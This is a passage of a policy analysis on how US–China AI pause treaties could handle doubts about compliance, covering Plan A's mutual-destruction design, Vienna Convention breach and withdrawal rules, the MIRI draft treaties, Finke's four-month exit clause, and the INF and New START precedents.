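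Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a deal in which, if one country breaks the terms, the other is supposed to destroy the violator's data centres. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on messages from the United States. Each country would also keep some chips in storage that the threat didn't cover, roughly matching what it had before the deal.

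The plan offers much less when the evidence is unclear. In one example quoted from the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job in 2031. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other over the phone until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure, short of destruction, for settling such a dispute. One of the plan's creators replied that governments would have to "muddle through" case by case, and that this would still be a significant improvement on the present.

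The reply is fair compared with having no deal at all, but it leaves a government that doubts the other's compliance to choose between a protest and the destruction of much of both economies. As the critique points out, nuclear deterrence has a clearer signal because radar can detect missiles in flight, whereas experts might disagree about whether a forbidden AI breakthrough had occurred. Plan A's design also allows a milder response, in which either country refuses to raise the ceiling until it gets an explanation. This would delay an innocent party for some time but would not destroy anything.

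### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to Plan A, doubts that the last resort would work. Under the plan, the world limits improvements in AI software but keeps adding chips, so total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

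This makes quarterly reviews useless against the worst violation late in the deal. Even a few days spent checking an alarm could be too long. A cheater might also copy its model and research out of the data centre before the missiles arrived, though the slow connections are meant to prevent that.

The larger problem is that a country may not be willing to respond to a violation. Nuclear weapons deter an attack because the attacker expects retaliation. In Plan A, the retaliation falls on whoever enforces the deal. If China destroyed American data centres, it would lose its own. Forethought calculates that the exchange would also cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth, so China might prefer to race rather than enforce the deal.

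The damage would extend well beyond computing, because the other side would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robot workforce to stop it from rebuilding quickly. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that in the scenario only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Destroying the machines at that point would destroy most of the economy that supported everyone else.

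Forethought suggests that a possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable and remove the delay, but also remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. A system with a 1% chance each quarter of wrongly detecting a violation would have about a one in three chance of attacking an innocent country within ten years. Even at 0.1%, the chance would be about 4%.

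Forethought's preferred alternative is to stop building chips and factories at first and let AI improve slowly through better software. A breakdown would then be less explosive, so governments would have more time to investigate doubts about compliance. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do. The alternative also gives up some safety benefits, because large models that reason in readable text may be easier to oversee than small ones that don't. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer. The slower breakdown seems a considerable advantage when doubts about compliance can't be resolved.

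The plan's creators estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Spread evenly, that risk would be about 1.6% a quarter. In the illustrative example, a ten-year pause that ended at the first false alarm would have a 98.5% chance of failing, even if both sides were otherwise perfectly content with it. Under the two-in-a-row rule, the chance would be about 30%. The 48% estimate covers all causes of failure, so it leaves little room for hasty reactions to alarms.

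Friedman argues that monitoring can show whether a party has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep the agreement as technology and leaders change. Placing data centres where a rival can destroy them might even lead someone to strike first during a false alarm. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, and add outside dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. This would gain much less time at first than Plan A, but a mistake would do much less damage.

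### What the proposals and the talks leave open

Few of the conditional proposals say how much doubt should end restraint, how long a party should wait, or how everyone could start again.

| Proposal | Doubt or event that ends restraint | Grace period | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer | Others no longer pause verifiably; no standard given | None | None |
| Pacing the Frontier | None; the signatories asked for tools | None | None |
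| American slowdown (Lifland and colleagues) | China accelerates or is about to dominate | In effect, the year China would need to catch up | Limits can tighten again |
| Plan A | A detected violation; unclear cases left to the governments | None fixed | None fixed |

Only the American slowdown comes close to having a working trigger rule, and someone would still have to decide what counts as acceleration. Anthropic could improve its offer without new technology by naming an outside body to judge alarms, committing to stay paused for a month while that body investigated, and stating what a rival would have to show before the pause resumed. Competitors would then know the terms, though they might still refuse them.

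The governments are further from such a rule than the companies are. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments could use the channel to ask about a suspicious building before anyone acted on an alarm.

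When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, by the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

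None of these announcements limits training, so neither government has yet promised a pause that the other could check. An American company that will pause only after verifying restraint in China has no Chinese commitment to verify, and under Anthropic's terms it can continue training.

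## Suspending obligations, withdrawing and resuming development

A company that has paused voluntarily can resume whenever it likes, but a government bound by a treaty can't lawfully do the same. If it resumes training because it wrongly suspects a rival of cheating, it becomes the first to break the agreement. The general law of treaties lets a state respond to a serious breach, and the treaty itself may let it leave, though neither option suits a government that has doubts but no proof.

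### What a breach allows

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets a state suspend or withdraw from a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty or in the convention. A state that suspends a treaty stops performing some or all of its duties but remains a party.

Under Article 60, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A secret training run far above the cap in the MIRI drafts would clearly be a material breach, but submitting a chip register a week late would not.

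The rules are stricter if the treaty has more than two parties, as both MIRI drafts intend. The other parties can end the treaty or expel the violator only if they all agree, so a single ally of the violator could block either step. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend its duties, but only towards the violator. This is useful in a trade agreement but makes little sense for a halt, because a country that resumes training does so with respect to every other party. The most relevant rule applies to treaties under which one party's breach "radically changes the position of every party". Any innocent party may then suspend its own duties, though it can't end the treaty for everyone. An AI halt would probably qualify, because a country that stays below the cap while another builds ASI gains nothing from its restraint.

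All of these rights depend on an actual breach. A government that is 96% sure its rival is cheating still has no right to suspend anything if the rival is innocent. If ten governments each suspended a treaty after a single alarm like the one in the earlier example, about seven would be violating the treaty themselves.

Refusing to admit inspectors is easier to prove than a secret training run, and it might itself be a material breach, because a halt can't achieve its purpose without verification. This would help a worried government under the book draft. Under the report draft, however, the inspection could be lawfully vetoed, and the government would then have no breach to cite.

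The procedure is also slow. A state that wants to suspend its obligations must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait three months, although it can move faster in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, they must seek a settlement. If they haven't reached one after 12 months, either can request a conciliation commission, which could take four months to appoint and another year to issue a non-binding report. The whole process could last about two and a half years. If AI methods improved threefold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of more than 15 in that time.

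The United States and China could probably skip most of this. The United States has never ratified the convention, and China joined with a reservation that excludes the article on conciliation. Both still accept much of the convention as customary law, including the basic rule on material breach. Each would therefore judge for itself whether the other had broken the treaty, and would then have to persuade everyone else.

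### Disarming before leaving

Both MIRI drafts have unlimited duration, and Article XV lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The phrase goes back to the 1963 test ban. Withdrawing this way requires much less evidence than Article 60 does, because the government decides for itself and a strong suspicion could be enough. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the MIRI drafts don't require a departing state to explain what the events were.

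The conditions for leaving are much harder to meet. The state must give 12 months' notice, and during that year it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI afterwards. It must hand over all its covered chip clusters and equipment for making advanced chips to approved control, or disable them permanently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the processors in phones and many of those in cars. A country with a large chip industry would therefore lose the equipment that makes these processors as well as its AI.

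| Agreement | Notice | Must the leaver disarm first? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | No |
| INF missile treaty | 6 months | No |
| New START | 3 months | No |
| Both MIRI drafts | 12 months | Yes |

Suppose a government suspects its rival of hiding 500,000 H100s, can't prove it, and decides to withdraw. It spends the next year giving up all its own chips. Under the report draft, the chips go to a place that the Executive Council approves, and the rival has a veto on that council. If the two governments can't agree on a place, the withdrawing government has to disable the chips. If the suspicion is correct, the rival still has its declared and hidden chips at the end of the year, and the hidden ones could have completed nearly eight training runs of 10^27 FLOP.

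If the rival was not cheating, the withdrawing state has still given up its AI industry. All it gains is an exemption from chip inspections, which is of no use because it no longer owns the chips. A government that suspects cheating does badly by withdrawing under Article XV whether or not it is right, and would do better to stay in the treaty and complain. To catch up with a cheating rival, it would have to keep its chips, expel the inspectors and break the treaty.

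There is still a serious argument for the clause. Nobody could reliably tell a government that honestly feared cheating from one that wanted an excuse to race. If suspicion alone allowed a country to leave with its chips, the treaty would constrain only governments that already wanted to comply. Scher and colleagues worry that one departure would lead to others, and they acknowledge that their conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They also concede that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. The year's notice would at least give some warning, because if a country announced its departure and then failed to start handing over chips, the others would know within weeks what it was planning.

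A state that withdraws remains exposed to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards ASI. But its promise not to retaliate would presumably lapse once it was no longer a party. Attacking it would be harder to justify legally than attacking a member, and more likely to provoke a response.

Neither draft has a clause for temporary suspension. A government that wanted to withhold some cooperation until a rival answered its questions would have to get every party's consent, including the rival's, or prove a material breach. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* describes the same position under a treaty that bans landmines, where a state has to find a ground for suspension in general international law if the treaty's own terms don't allow it.

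### Finke's four months

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July workshop paper, Finke (2026) begins by asking how such an agreement should end. The paper assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a cap on training compute, and that no signatory can shut down another's chips. Countries would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke proposes a first term of five years. At the start, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties hadn't agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

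The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquiring enough chips for a training run at the cap and starting to build a site for them. The signatories need to be free of the cap before that site is ready, so the notice period shouldn't be longer than the construction. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allowed 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four, and Finke chose the shorter figure. Four months is fairly short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier survey of 86 international agreements.

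This reasoning works for an outsider whose construction site is visible from space, but not for a party that cheats with chips it already has, because that party has nothing left to build. In four months, 500,000 hidden H100s could complete two runs of 10^27 FLOP and more than half of a third run. Finke's clause would still serve a government that doubts compliance better than Article XV, since it is eight months quicker and lets the withdrawing government keep its chips, though these differences also make it easier to abuse.

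Finke wouldn't include a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. The paper cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and the disputes over withdrawals from other treaties. The naval treaty is a weak precedent for having no exit, because any party could end it with two years' notice and without giving a reason, and Japan did so in 1934.

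On sovereignty, Finke argues more convincingly that governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little room to change their minds. Article XV probably has this problem, because a government that would lose its chips by leaving lawfully may prefer to cheat. However, as Finke recognises, developers who expected a fixed-term agreement to lapse could spend its last years getting ready to race.

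### The INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States noticed worrying Russian activity as early as 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and formally accused it of a violation in July 2014.

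American intelligence later said Russia had disguised the programme by splitting the tests in two. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Each set of tests looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a banned weapon. An AI developer could likewise split forbidden work into pieces that each looked permissible.

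Russia denied the violation throughout. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers and journalists, but American officials stayed away because seeing the canister would not show how far the missile could fly. By then, according to the White House, nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed.

On February 2, 2019, the United States used both legal routes at once. It immediately suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty because of Russia's material breach and gave the six months' notice required for withdrawal, citing the same breach as the extraordinary event (*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 2019). Russia could still save the treaty by destroying the missiles within those six months. Instead, President Putin announced a matching suspension the same day, and the formal decree followed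 a month later (Isachenkov, *Putin suspends Russian obligations under INF nuclear pact*, 2019).

The treaty ended on August 2. On August 18 the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Scher and colleagues note that in 2025 Russia announced it would no longer abide by the limits either.

Using both routes meant that the Americans did not have to keep meeting their obligations during the six-month notice period. They could do this only because they were confident of a breach, and that confidence came more than ten years after the first signs. They could safely take that long. In early 2017 the incoming defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the violation would not give Russia a significant military advantage.

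The United States had also prepared by researching new missiles from December 2017. The treaty permitted this research as long as nobody tested or built the missiles, which helps explain how the United States could test one 16 days after the treaty ended. The MIRI drafts leave much less room for such preparation because they restrict research as well as training. A government that suspected cheating would have to wait with its researchers idle or working on other things, and it would start from further behind if it was right.

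### New START

Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 went differently, because both sides kept to the main limits for years without inspections. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 18 inspections a year. According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), the two countries agreed to stop inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance.

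Putin announced the suspension on February 21. Russia claimed that the United States was in material breach, and that American hostility over Ukraine amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. The Vienna Convention recognises the second ground, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis for the treaty and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. The United States rejected both claims and called the suspension legally invalid. On that view, every missed notification was a further violation. VOA reported that, according to Western experts, the treaty did not provide for suspension. A government that suspended one of the MIRI drafts would invite the same objection that the suspension was invalid.

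The American response is a useful model for a state that doubts another's compliance. The United States took what it called proportionate and reversible countermeasures rather than suspending the treaty. It withheld its twice-yearly data from March and its daily notifications from June, but voluntarily published its total numbers in between. These steps put some pressure on Russia without adding warheads.

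Inspections did not resume after the American countermeasures. The US State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) stated that the United States could not certify Russian compliance as of the end of 2024. The treaty expired in February 2026, almost six years after inspections had stopped. *Treaties in Limbo*, a student analysis in the Fordham International Law Journal, points out that the Vienna Convention sets no limit on how long a suspension may last. It adds that the countermeasures also reduced transparency, so each side had to rely more on assumptions about the other.

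Restraint probably lasted because neither country would have gained much from extra warheads, and both could still count missile silos by satellite. A country's promise to stay below 10^24 FLOP after expelling inspectors would be much less reassuring.

An AI treaty could still borrow the countermeasures. If a host refused an inspection, the worried government might be allowed to withhold its own data, or its approval of the host's permitted training runs, for 60 days at a time. It should not be allowed to suspend the training cap, because a country with a million declared H100s could complete a 10^27 run in about 23 days and couldn't undo the result when the suspension ended. The Vienna Convention requires states to avoid acts that would obstruct a suspended treaty's resumption, and training a much more powerful model would surely obstruct it.

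### When doubt is enough to resume

A government may decide to resume whatever the law allows. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival's cheating, L its loss if it keeps its restraint while the rival cheats, and R its loss from racing. If restraint costs nothing when the rival is honest, the expected loss from restraint is p × L. The government does better to resume when

p × L > R, or p > R ÷ L

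Suppose the losses run from 0 to 100, where 100 is human extinction. If R is 20 and L is 80, the threshold is 25%, so a government would break the treaty after a single alarm, which raised the probability of cheating to 30%. If R is 80 and L is 90, the threshold is 89%, so the government would keep its restraint after a second independent alarm (77%) and give it up only after the third (96%).

These governments could have the same intelligence about their rival and differ only over whether anyone could control ASI. Suppose both rate life under a rival that controlled ASI as a loss of 80, and both put their chance of losing a race at one in four. The first government is sure that whoever builds ASI will control it. It therefore expects to lose 80 if the rival cheats successfully, and a quarter of that, or 20, in a race.

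The second government thinks that a single hidden project has a 50% chance of producing an ASI that escapes control and kills everyone. In a race it puts the chance at 75%, because both sides would hurry. Its losses are then

L = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90

R = 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80

The table applies the same method to other beliefs. It assumes that a cheater will certainly build ASI if nobody races it.

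| Chance of losing control: hidden project | Chance of losing control: race | L | R | Resume if suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 10% | 10% | 82 | 28 | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 90 | 60 | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 | Never |

Scher and colleagues argue in the report draft that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments agree to a halt. Even if they are right, the second row shows that a leader who signed for that reason would withdraw once suspicion reached 34%, barely more than a single alarm produces. This threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to live under a rival's ASI. If that loss were 10 instead of 80, the same leader would stay until suspicion reached about 64%. A halt therefore needs leaders who either fear ASI much more than they would need to in order to sign, or fear their rival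 much less than US and Chinese leaders do now.

The last row describes something close to the MIRI view. A government that is certain any ASI would kill everyone has no reason to build one, even if it is sure a rival is doing so. Doubt about a rival's compliance would not lead such a government to race, though it might well lead to sabotage or an air strike.

Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may face this choice between restraint and racing, but they offer no advice on how to make it. Their account of the danger implies that leaders should nearly always keep the halt and act against the covert project. But leaders may not agree with that account, and they might know more about the rival's chips than about the risks of ASI.

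### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the decision as final, but a government can often wait. At 30% suspicion, the first government is above its threshold for resuming development. If it could first get an inspection like the one in the earlier example, the inspectors would find nothing in about four cases out of five. Its suspicion would then fall to 11%, and it would no longer want to leave. If the inspection took a week, it would almost certainly be worth waiting for. If the rival stalled for a year, the harm from waiting might outweigh the value of the information.

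It also assumes that a race would go equally well whether or not the rival had cheated. A cheater would have a head start. If the first government expected to lose a race against a cheater three times in four, racing would cost it 60 in that case and 20 against an honest rival. It should then resume only if

80p > 60p + 20(1 − p)

which is true when p exceeds 50%. Its original threshold was half that. A late discovery can therefore weaken the case for racing, because the government may be too far behind to win, although leaders who think they have already lost ground don't always reason this way.

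Sanctions and the threat of attack give a government more to lose by resuming development. If they added 20 to R, the first government's threshold would rise from 25% to 50%, and the second would never resume. Such penalties could therefore keep a treaty in force despite quite serious doubts about compliance, provided that other governments were willing to impose them on a superpower. The penalties would also make governments more reluctant to sign.

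The rival's reaction may matter most. Suppose a government starts recalling researchers and upgrading its data centres in case it has to resume development. Its rival, which has complied throughout and initially saw a 5% chance that the government was cheating, can't tell whether these preparations are a precaution or a sign of cheating. If a cheater is eight times as likely as an honest party to make them, the rival's estimate rises to about 30%. If its threshold for resuming development is 25%, it would then resume, and the first government would take this as proof that it had been right to worry.
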